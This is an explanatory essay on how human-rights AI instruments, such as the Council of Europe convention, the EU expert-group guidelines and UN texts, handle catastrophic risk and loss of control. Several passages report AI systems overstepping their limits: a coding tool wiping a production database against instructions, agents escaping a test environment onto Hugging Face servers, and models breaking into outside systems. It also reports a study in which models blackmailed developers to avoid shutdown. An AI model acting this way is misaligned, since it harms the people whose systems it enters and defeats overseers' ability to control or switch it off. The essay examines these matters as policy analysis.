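# Catastrophic AI risk in rights-based instruments: what drafters kept, dropped or added

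## What rights-based AI instruments are, and how to tell whether they cover catastrophic risk

A rights-based AI instrument is a treaty, recommendation, guideline, report or bill on artificial intelligence whose stated purpose is to protect human rights. Most deal with harms that people already suffer from automated systems, such as biased hiring or unexplained welfare decisions. Meanwhile, the concern that advanced AI could cause death on a vast scale, or that people could permanently lose control of it, has moved from the research literature into politics. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, publicly warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library included the warning in a briefing for a debate the following January.

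People who follow rights-based texts disagree about whether these texts can cover catastrophic risk. Some hold that putting the risk in the language of rights weakens or removes the concern (the dilution claim). Others think that rights language can bring the risk into law that would otherwise omit it (the carrying claim). Both claims are about how a text changes during drafting, so the evidence for either is mostly in the record of drafts.

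### The kinds of text and whom they bind

Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and a signature alone does not commit a state to carry out the terms. The main treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them by Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. Once in force, the convention will reach companies only through states, each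 of which must declare how it will handle private firms. Norway has promised to apply the convention's own rules to them, and Ukraine has promised to take "other appropriate measures".

A recommendation from a United Nations agency is weaker in law. UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and member states don't have to obey it. However, they must report periodically on the action they have taken on UNESCO's recommendations, under Article VIII of its constitution (1947 printing, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand).

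National human rights institutions are public bodies, independent of government, that promote and monitor human rights in one country. Their guidance works only to the extent that ministries, courts or companies choose to follow it. Parliamentary reports are limited in much the same way. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, into what regulation might safeguard human rights as people develop and use AI. The government can reject the committee's recommendations.

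A bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it. Unlike the other texts, it can then impose duties directly on the companies that build AI.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Legislators have set a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), is not a rights-based text, but it has one of the few statutory definitions. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) gives this definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's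 briefing, adds that the harm must come from a single incident. The qualifying scenarios include help with biological or nuclear weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. Harm from lawful federal government activity does not count. A ferry disaster can kill more than 50 people, so a clause written to California's standard would cover extinction without addressing it specifically.

Loss of control is a separate idea from catastrophic risk, though the two overlap. If a terrorist engineered a pandemic using a model that followed instructions, that would be a catastrophe without any loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), successor to a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly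 or impossible. Some experts consider outcomes as severe as extinction plausible and others do not, because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of loss of control as a separate research priority.

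The scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* involve active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. Control can also be lost passively. According to the House of Lords Library, people may stop exercising proper oversight because a system's decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust automated answers too much, or because competitors push them to automate. An article on human oversight in a rights-based instrument is clearly relevant to passive loss of control, but much less clearly relevant to a system that resists shutdown.

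*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared a range of official definitions of loss of control and found no common meaning. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, it is enough that people lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An AI coding tool that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would arguably meet that definition. It would not have met the one in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than both, covering a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues also pointed out that the 2025 report left unclear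 whether an incident still counted as loss of control if recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition makes clear that it does.

The narrower sense of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it, is the useful one for judging rights-based texts. Under the wider definitions, almost any clause about reliable software would count, which would make it trivial to ask whether a text covers loss of control.

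### How these differ from the usual rights harms

Rights texts usually address harm to a particular person from a decision that an identifiable body made or relied on, and the law gives that person a way to complain afterwards. In the Council of Europe's convention, Article 10 concerns discrimination and Article 11 privacy. Article 14, on remedies, requires that affected people have enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. The UK committee began with similar concerns, focusing particularly on privacy and data use and on discrimination and bias, as Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported.

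A catastrophe fits that pattern badly. It may begin inside a developer's own systems, before anyone has used the model to make a decision about a person. It may have millions of victims, none better placed to complain than the others. Most importantly, a remedy does little good after mass death, so nearly all the useful work has to be done beforehand.

Catastrophic AI risk still falls within human rights law, since mass death is the largest possible violation of the right to life. Regulators have already grouped catastrophic harms with harms to rights. The EU calls the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models systemic risks (other laws define the term differently). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU code requires providers to always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive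 cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International mentions fundamental rights and loss of control in the same sentence as examples of systemic risk. However, the EU code is a safety text that also covers rights, so it doesn't show whether rights texts cover safety.

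### From first draft to implementation

Experts usually begin the drafting, under a mandate that can determine much of an instrument's content in advance. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with its convention, ministers told the drafting committee to base the treaty on the organisation's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to make it "conducive to innovation". Their instructions neither mentioned nor excluded catastrophe.

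Consultation lets outsiders comment on a draft or sit in on the talks. The Council of Europe says 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part in its talks. Then the states, or the parties in a legislature, negotiate. They usually go through the whole text several times, and any provision can change until the last reading. The Council of Europe (2023) published its December 2023 draft after a second reading, with a third still to come and every provision open to reservations. Adoption fixes the wording, but implementation can matter as much, because officials then write the guidance and assessment methods that set out how the general terms apply in practice.

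A concern can go missing at any of these points, for different reasons. If catastrophic risk appears in no draft, the experts may have thought it outside their mandate, or they may have been writing before many governments took it seriously. Either way, rights language cannot have weakened a concern that the text never contained. If an outside group asked for a clause and was refused, the drafters knew of the concern and declined to include it, but the text still lost nothing. A concern that is added late, after negotiators have read a new report or watched an accident, is evidence for the carrying claim.

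The drafting record shows a text becoming weaker only when a provision is removed or demoted. A clause on loss of control may appear in one draft but not the next, a duty in an article may become a remark in the preamble, or "shall" may become "may". The dilution claim needs evidence of such a change, but the change does not prove the claim by itself. The cause might have been a government guarding its defence programmes, or an industry lobby, with rights language playing no part.

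Changing a definition does not necessarily reduce what it covers, either. In an early analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the threshold for catastrophic risk was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. By the Assembly's September 2025 analysis, it had fallen to 50. The lower threshold takes in smaller disasters, but a search for the words "catastrophic risk" alone would miss the change because they appear in both versions.

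### Four questions to ask of a clause

1. Is the content named, functional or absent? Named content mentions catastrophe, extinction, superintelligence or loss of control in so many words. Functional content is a duty or power that would apply to such a risk without naming it. Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention is a fair example: each state must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

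2. Is it operative or preambular? An operative provision imposes a duty or grants a power. A preamble gives reasons and can guide interpretation, but nobody can breach it. Commentary belongs with the preamble. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes an aim to cover "not only current but future risks", and also carries a notice that the report is no authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

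3. At which stage did it appear or vanish? The answer needs at least two dated versions of the text, and preferably the comments that came between them.

4. Whom does it bind, and to do what? Under Article 16(4) a state must assess the need for a ban. It need not impose one.

Here is the test at work on a treaty clause in two versions. Both are invented.

> *Second draft (invented):* Each Party shall ensure that a public authority can suspend any AI system that gravely endangers the right to life, including a system that has escaped human control.
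>
> *Adopted text (invented):* Each Party shall ensure that a public authority can suspend any AI system that gravely endangers the right to life.

Suppose also that the missing words reappeared in the preamble, as "Mindful that AI systems may escape human control". The adopted article would then have operative functional content, while the named content would appear only in the preamble. Moving the named words out of the article between the second draft and adoption is a demotion, so it counts as evidence for the dilution claim.

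How much this matters is debatable. The word "including" only introduced an example, so the power would still cover a system that had escaped and was endangering lives. In practice the loss could be greater, because a ministry working from the adopted article has less reason to prepare its authority for a system that resists shutdown. But a power to suspend a system assumes that somebody can still stop it, and under the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, doing so has become very costly or impossible. Even the second draft, with its fuller wording, therefore gave little protection against loss of control. Both versions offer more protection against a dangerous system that its operator can still switch off.

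The clause binds states that ratify the treaty and would affect a developer only through national law. Exemptions could narrow its scope further. Article 3(3) of the real convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. With a similar exemption, the invented power might not apply to a model still in training.

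### Where the test can mislead

Searching for words is quick and repeatable, but it misses passages that address a risk without naming it. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI and found that most never used the term "loss of control". They had to compare the scenarios with four official definitions, and 40 scenarios passed. A search can also produce false hits. In US cybersecurity documents, "loss of control" can refer to unauthorised access to personal information, and this mistake is likely in rights texts because they contain many privacy provisions.

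Reading for function has the opposite fault, which is worse for readers who already favour an answer. Every rights text protects life somewhere, and most call for some assessment of risk, so a generous enough reader can find coverage of catastrophic risk in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this easier because it ties the danger partly to ordinary deployment choices, such as whether a system can access the internet or is allowed to move money. A clause on access rights in a hospital database could then be counted as protection against extinction.

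A functional reading of a provision deserves credit if the reader can name the body that would use it, the system the body would use it on, and a step the body could take before the harm occurred, all without new legislation. Article 16(4) meets this test only in part. A government could rely on it to consider banning a dangerous use, but would need domestic law to impose the ban. The article also concerns "certain uses" of AI, which better fits a model that somebody misuses than one that nobody is directing.

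## The case that rights language weakens catastrophic risk

The dilution claim is that policymakers do less about catastrophic AI risk when it is presented alongside rights issues. If the claim is right, a minister who reads a briefing warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity will do more than one whose briefing covers the same danger in a paragraph between biased hiring and the right to an explanation.

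The strongest form of the claim is that describing catastrophic risk in rights terms makes a catastrophe look like one more rights harm and lets officials believe they have dealt with the danger. A vague clause could then be worse than no clause, because someone might at least notice an obvious gap and fill it.

### Who makes the claim

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), comes close to this argument. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, says its staff tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction "without mincing words". The group reasons that preventing superintelligence would require sacrifices that countries will not make unless they are convinced of the danger, and that softer wording would not convince them.

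By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, and roughly half of the British ones it briefs go on to support its campaign. Legislators will evidently listen to a blunt warning. It is unknown whether they would have responded less to a warning in rights language, because ControlAI did not try both on comparable groups. Andrea does not discuss rights language, so the group only implies that such language dilutes the warning.

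ControlAI also restates extinction risk in other terms. Its British supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. One supporter's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill describes such AI as a danger to national security and international stability, able to "escape human oversight". That description covers loss of control but not extinction. If replacing the word "extinction" is enough to dilute the concern, national security language dilutes it too. A more defensible claim is that rights language is a particularly bad way to restate the concern.

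Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped to write rights-based AI guidelines for the European Commission and saw their passage on long-term risk cut down. He would be a natural person to argue that rights language dilutes catastrophic risk, but he blames industry instead. The case for dilution therefore has to rest mainly on how rights law works.

### How rights law might weaken the concern

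Rights law usually focuses on an identifiable victim, which suits catastrophe badly and tends to lead drafters to clauses on notice, consent and redress. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the first version of the text that Metzinger worked on, has many such clauses. Its principle of justice, for example, requires AI systems to give users effective redress if harm occurs. But the group also wanted to protect whole societies from ideological polarisation, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the final version, includes future generations among those whom AI should benefit. Rights-based texts can evidently protect people nobody can identify, though neither phrase specifies what a developer should do.

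The need to balance rights against other aims is probably a more serious problem. States may restrict most rights, but the restriction must be proportionate. It must serve a legitimate aim, no milder measure should be enough, and the benefit must justify the harm to the right. A ban on building a certain kind of AI would restrict the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of science, which the draft lists as parts of individual freedom. A developer could therefore challenge the ban under rights law. The ban could be hard to justify because the developer's loss would be certain and immediate, while the catastrophe might never happen.

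Supporters of a ban can reply that balancing also takes account of the size of a harm, so even a small chance of extinction could outweigh a large commercial loss. Agreeing on that chance is difficult. The expert group wrote in a footnote that science cannot compute the probability of "black swans", very rare events with a high impact. Some rights are also exempt from balancing. No state may torture people, for example, whatever it hopes to gain. Metzinger used rights in this absolute sense. According to *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, he objected that not everything is negotiable, least of all fundamental rights.

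Rights bodies also deal mostly with harm that has happened or is close. The expert group considered it an advantage that Europe has applied fundamental rights for decades, because relying on them reduces regulatory uncertainty. That experience helps a company worried about biased hiring, but it includes no cases of human extinction. Rights-based texts do often require people to look ahead, however. According to Klöver and Fanta, the final guidelines call for an assessment of a technology's effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops it, and courts have recognised duties to protect life in advance. Such an assessment will cover catastrophe only if the assessor considers it plausible.

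Another worry is that rights law regulates what people do with AI more readily than what they build. *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) describes how the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, banning some and setting conditions for others. A model that escaped during training would not yet have a use to classify. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background), two ethicists from the expert group made a related complaint about the Commission's 2020 White Paper. They wanted developers to build ethics in from the start, and thought that a focus on high-risk applications would miss medium-term harm.

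It isn't clear that rights language is to blame for this. Rugani describes the proposal's structure as risk-based, an approach most respondents to the Commission's consultation favoured. One of its two high-risk categories consists of safety components in products. That looks more like product-safety law than human rights law. The expert group's draft, which rested more heavily on rights, covered people who develop AI as well as those who deploy or use it.

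Finally, a long list of concerns may leave less attention for each, a problem that a campaigner with one message does not have. The draft contained five principles, ten requirements and five "critical concerns", with long-term risk the last of the five. But a long list can include a minority's concern that would otherwise be left out, and a short list could easily omit catastrophe altogether, particularly if its drafters think it far-fetched.

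### The EU expert group's two versions

The same guidelines are the best documented case in which a rights-based text's passage on long-term AI risk shrank during drafting. The Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta included the lobbying associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group.

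The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February 2019. It aimed to agree on the first two chapters in principle on 14 February, and it published the final version on 8 April. Neither version is binding, so the long-term passage was advice in both.

In December, the passage was in the chapter on fundamental rights, under a notice that the subject was "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed how far it raised concerns. The group called the scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that each generation of self-improving AGI might build a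 more powerful successor, and that nothing would guarantee the later ones kept human values, even if the designers had carefully given those values to the first.

That footnote describes a route to loss of control without using that term. The draft argues for taking it seriously on risk-assessment grounds, since an unlikely harm may still deserve attention if it is great enough. It mentions rights mostly in passing. Another footnote warns that artificial moral agents could threaten human autonomy and self-determination, and a third says that conscious machines might need rights themselves.

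| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Chapter on fundamental rights | Section of examples after the main chapters |
| Scenarios | Three, each with an explanatory footnote | A list in one footnote |
| How control could be lost | Self-improving AGI may lose its human values | No explanation |
| Members' views | No agreement on how far the scenarios raise concerns | Some see long-term concerns, many others think them unrealistic |
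| Advice | Keep the risks in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty | Keep the risks in mind and reassess them regularly |

Critics have overstated how much the guidelines cut on long-term risks. Metzinger wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in an op-ed extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", although they then quoted a footnote that survived. The main text also kept a short paragraph on these risks.

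The final footnote is much weaker than the December passage because it omits the reasons for concern and the advice to invest in finding out more. A search for "superintelligence" would suggest that the group had strengthened its text, since the word appears in the footnote but not in the December passage.

### How the red lines became concerns

Metzinger's best-known complaint is about a different part of the guidelines. He and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula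 Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC said the removal was secured by the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

Some of the softening probably happened before the public saw anything. The December draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and it accepted scoring citizens within a limited area of life if the procedure was transparent and, ideally, people could opt out. By 19 March, Metzinger was telling an audience at the Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained. He added that the text still recognised situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

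He called the wider practice "ethics washing", meaning that companies or governments cultivate a debate about ethics to delay or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he urged universities to take over the debate from industry.

### Whether rights language was responsible

The guidelines were based on fundamental rights in both December and April, so the rights basis alone can't explain why the passage on long-term risk shrank in between. It might have had a gradual effect, as members got used to thinking in terms of individual users and present harms, but nothing in their published accounts suggests this.

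The group also softened its language on the red lines for mass scoring and covert identification, which are harms that rights law handles well. Industry pressure explains this more easily than rights language does, which also makes it harder to support the claim that rights language dilutes catastrophic risk.

It explains the long-term passage less well. Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest resistance there came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no response from either, and says only that the passage went too far for them. Both had co-written the framework from which the draft took its five ethical principles, and that framework may have left no room for long-term risk, but the article doesn't give this as their reason. The final footnote points to a simpler reason, that many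 members thought the scenarios unrealistic, and that objection doesn't depend on rights language.

Metzinger has repeatedly defended the rights basis. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes his view that the guidelines' legal anchoring in European fundamental values is "excellent", while the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger late in the process on text that did not reach the final version. When the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked Metzinger whether insisting on ethical standards had been the wrong direction, he said no and called the basic European idea exactly right.

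He objected instead to another part of the framing, the term "trustworthy AI", which he regarded as conceptual nonsense that served to develop future markets. The draft gives this view some support. The group wrote that it wanted to use ethics to "develop a unique brand of AI", and a passage about machines slipping out of human control would not help to sell that brand. If the wording of the guidelines did weaken the concern about catastrophic risk, the commercial language is more likely to be the cause than the language of rights.

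The public consultation could also have played a part, since the group had asked specifically for views on the long-term passage. It received 506 contributions. Rugani credits them with several changes, including the removal of a principle called "do good" and a new section on tensions between ethical principles, but does not mention long-term risk.

### What would show dilution at work

The case lacks evidence from the time of why the group cut the passage. It would be dilution if the group cut it because a member argued that extinction infringes no particular person's rights, or that limits on self-improving AI would restrict research disproportionately. Minutes or internal comments could show this. Metzinger's slides also mention a plan to summarise the main feedback and the group's replies, and such a summary might include the reason.

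A pattern across many texts would be weaker evidence, but still useful. If the same opponents attacked both familiar rights concerns and catastrophic ones, and the familiar concerns were regularly restored sooner, rights language might be helping them. The expert group offers one example. Its second report, later in 2019, recommended a ban on mass scoring, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. Loss of control returned later, as a systemic risk in the code of practice for general-purpose models. But there is another explanation for this difference. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) traces the ban to alarm at China's Social Credit System, announced in 2014, and in 2019 nobody could point to a comparable project for self-improving AI.

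## The case that rights language can carry catastrophic risk

The argument that rights language can carry catastrophic risk starts from a duty most governments already have. Human rights treaties protect the right to life, and courts have long held that governments must protect people from some dangers created by others, as well as refrain from killing. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation. If it extends to AI that might escape control, a government must act on the danger whether or not campaigners have persuaded its ministers to worry about extinction.

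The argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to life, which the state must protect as well as respect.
2. The state must therefore take reasonable measures against threats to life that it can foresee, including threats from private companies.
3. This duty covers dangerous activities before they hurt anyone, and harms that build up slowly across a whole population.
4. Developing AI that may escape its developer's control is a dangerous activity of this kind, so the state must regulate it.

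The first two steps are settled law, and the third is mostly settled. The fourth is an inference from cases about a stalker, a rubbish tip and climate change.

### How the duty to protect life grew

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, interprets this article in detail in *General comment No. 36* (2019). In the Committee's view, states must take reasonable measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies, provided the measures do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. A state may be in breach even if nobody dies, which is essential for catastrophic risk because such risk has to be dealt with beforehand. The treaty is binding, but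 the general comment itself is not.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council of Europe's member states, started with a narrower duty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The Court held that the police must do what can reasonably be expected of them when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person's life. The family lost this part of the case because the judges did not think the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

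*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) extended the duty to people whom nobody had singled out. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and the waste buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger almost two years earlier. The Court found a violation of the right to life and held that states must regulate any activity that may endanger life, particularly inherently dangerous industrial activities. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision.

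This is the most useful precedent for catastrophic AI risk. Rules on licensing and security apply to the developer's own premises before it releases anything, so they could cover a model that escapes during training.

The Court dealt with slow and diffuse harm in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that the country's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves, and the Court agreed that Switzerland had failed to put an adequate legal framework in place. It based this finding on the right to private and family life and left open whether the right to life applied. The Human Rights Committee, however, considers that protecting the right to life requires states to preserve the environment against climate change caused by public and private actors, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies,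 Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018).

The UN human rights office has since applied this body of law to AI in a June 2026 report on states' duty of due diligence. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces that duty to old disputes between states over cross-border pollution and mines at sea. The office took its standard from a 2025 opinion on climate by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. States must assess risks in advance, using the best available science and independent monitoring. They cannot claim that risks already documented in the scientific literature were unforeseeable, and if they cannot assess or reduce a risk in certain sensitive areas, they may have to refrain from deploying the system.

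Those areas are mostly familiar. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the report, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, lists law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications. A duty not to deploy a system would also do little about one that is dangerous before it is deployed. By June, the office therefore had most of the legal reasoning it needed to address loss of control, but it used that reasoning mainly for other harms.

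### Whether the risk is "real and immediate"

The Court has not read "immediate" as excluding every danger that is years away. It treated the Istanbul tip as an immediate risk although the tip took two years to explode. For climate change, the Court asked whether a threat to life was serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time.

"Ascertainable" is harder to satisfy. In the Swiss case, the judges could rely on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. No comparable agreement exists on AI. Since experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, a government could reasonably argue that the danger is not yet ascertainable.

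A claimant would do better to argue from containment failures, which have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and gained full access to one (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Gizmodo, *UN human rights chief says a handful of men have almost unlimited*). After these incidents, a government that hosts such a company cannot call another escape unforeseeable.

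Nobody died in either case, but under *Öneryıldız* the claimant would not have to prove that extinction is likely. It might be enough to show that an escaped model could kill some people, for instance by disabling a hospital's systems. However, a court would probably fit the remedy to the danger proved. It might order stricter security and independent inspection, which would also help against larger dangers, but it would be unlikely to order a halt to the development of superintelligence.

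### Who could complain, and against which state

The European Court accepts complaints only from victims, not on behalf of the public at large, so it is hard to bring a complaint about extinction, which would affect everyone. In the Swiss case, four women applied alongside the association. The Court rejected the women's complaints because none had shown that climate change affected her with particular intensity or that she had a pressing need for individual protection. It let the association proceed because of the special features of climate change, so a group worried about AI would have to persuade the Court to make a second exception.

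This obstacle affects litigation more than the duty itself. A parliamentary committee can recommend a law without waiting for a victim, and the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a ban on uncontrollable AI. Litigation is also slow. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won in 2024. The Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough.

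Jurisdiction is a more serious difficulty, since most people live outside the countries where frontier developers are based. The Human Rights Committee takes a broad view of it. In its general comment, the Committee says that states must regulate activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad, including activities by companies based there. On this reading, the United States must exercise some control over developers in California to protect people in Kenya.

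The European Court takes a much narrower view. On the day of the Swiss judgment, it decided *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others*, in which six young Portuguese people had complained about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The Court held that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over the applicants. By the same reasoning, a person in Lisbon could complain to the Court that Portugal had failed to protect them from an American model, but not that Britain had failed to control a developer in London. Portugal can restrict how people use a foreign model on its own territory, but it cannot inspect the laboratory that developed it.

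The legal argument is weakest in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI development, the United States and China. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation, and it has long argued that the treaty applies only within its own territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, and neither belongs to the Council of Europe. The argument is strongest in countries with little power over frontier development, though Britain is a partial exception because it is subject to the European Court and hosts Google DeepMind.

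### Whether people not yet born can hold rights

Many people who worry about extinction care most about the generations that would never live. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, adopted by a group of legal experts in February 2023, are the most ambitious attempt to bring such people into human rights law. The experts reasoned that because no human rights treaty limits rights to people living now, states already have obligations to future generations, including a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to them. No state has to follow the principles, and the European Court disagrees with them on the central point. In the Swiss case, it held that legal obligations under its convention extend to people currently alive, although it recognised that later generations would bear a growing burden.

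The principles also fit extinction less well than they fit climate change. They define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will exist. Read literally, they cover harms such as pollution, which people born later would have to live with, but not extinction, which would leave no future generations to hold the rights. The experts specified that they were not recognising any right to be born, so that the principles could not be used to restrict abortion.

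An advocate can avoid this problem by leaving the unborn out of the argument. Extinction within the next few decades would kill many people who are alive today and already have a legal right to life. Future generations matter more if people lose control gradually and survive, because their descendants would be born into a world they could not govern.

### The precedent of weapons of mass destruction

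Human rights bodies have dealt with the possibility of mass death before. In 1984 the UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern in *CCPR General Comment No. 14* that nuclear weapons threatened human life and absorbed resources needed elsewhere. When the Committee replaced that comment, it considered a draft describing the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction as "prima facie" (at first sight) incompatible with the right to life. One member, Mr Politi, objected that readers might think closer analysis could make such weapons acceptable, according to a meeting record. The adopted text omits "prima facie". It describes these weapons as able to destroy human life "on a catastrophic scale" and as incompatible with respect for the right to life.

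Here experts made a rights text stronger on catastrophe as they drafted it, the opposite of what the dilution claim predicts. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states opposed the change, arguing that these weapons fell outside the Covenant altogether. The Committee still called on states to stop proliferation, destroy their stockpiles and pay reparations to victims of nuclear use and testing. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) describes the April 2018 meeting at which the Committee adopted the introductory paragraphs on these weapons and on new weapons generally.

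The Committee could be firm partly because its members are independent experts. States could comment on the draft but, unlike in treaty negotiations, could not veto it. They could also ignore the result, and the nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons.

The passage on new weapons comes closer to AI. The Committee wanted states to consider the right to life while they are still studying or developing a weapon. It gave autonomous weapons as an example, and thought nobody should develop or use them without first establishing that their use would be lawful. In principle, the same rule could require the developer of a model that might escape control to show beforehand that it could contain the model. But the Committee wrote the passage for weapons, and most frontier models are commercial products that governments want their companies to build.

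### When the UN human rights office took up existential risk

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is the most prominent official to connect human rights with AI catastrophe. In *HRC 63*, his address of 7 September to the 63rd session of the UN Human Rights Council, Türk (2026) told governments that he shared insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

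The UN rights chief asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. No company's name appears in the transcript, but The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that he had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

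His two examples differ in strength. The escape probably refers to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents entered another company's real servers. Gizmodo traces the blackmail to 2025 Anthropic research that placed 16 models in invented workplace scenarios to see what they would do under pressure. No real engineer was blackmailed, though the example does show a tendency that developers should worry about.

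Türk's earlier warnings were about other harms. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report on AI that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published before he took over, covered harms such as digital welfare systems that may exclude the people who most need help. In February 2023 he warned that recent advances in AI gravely threatened human rights, according to The Star's *UN says AI poses 'serious risk' for human rights* (2023). By late 2025 he was comparing unregulated AI to Frankenstein's monster, but the rights he listed as under threat were privacy, political participation, free expression and work, SpaceDaily reported. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told UN News (2026) that inequity, bias and discrimination were the biggest human rights risk.

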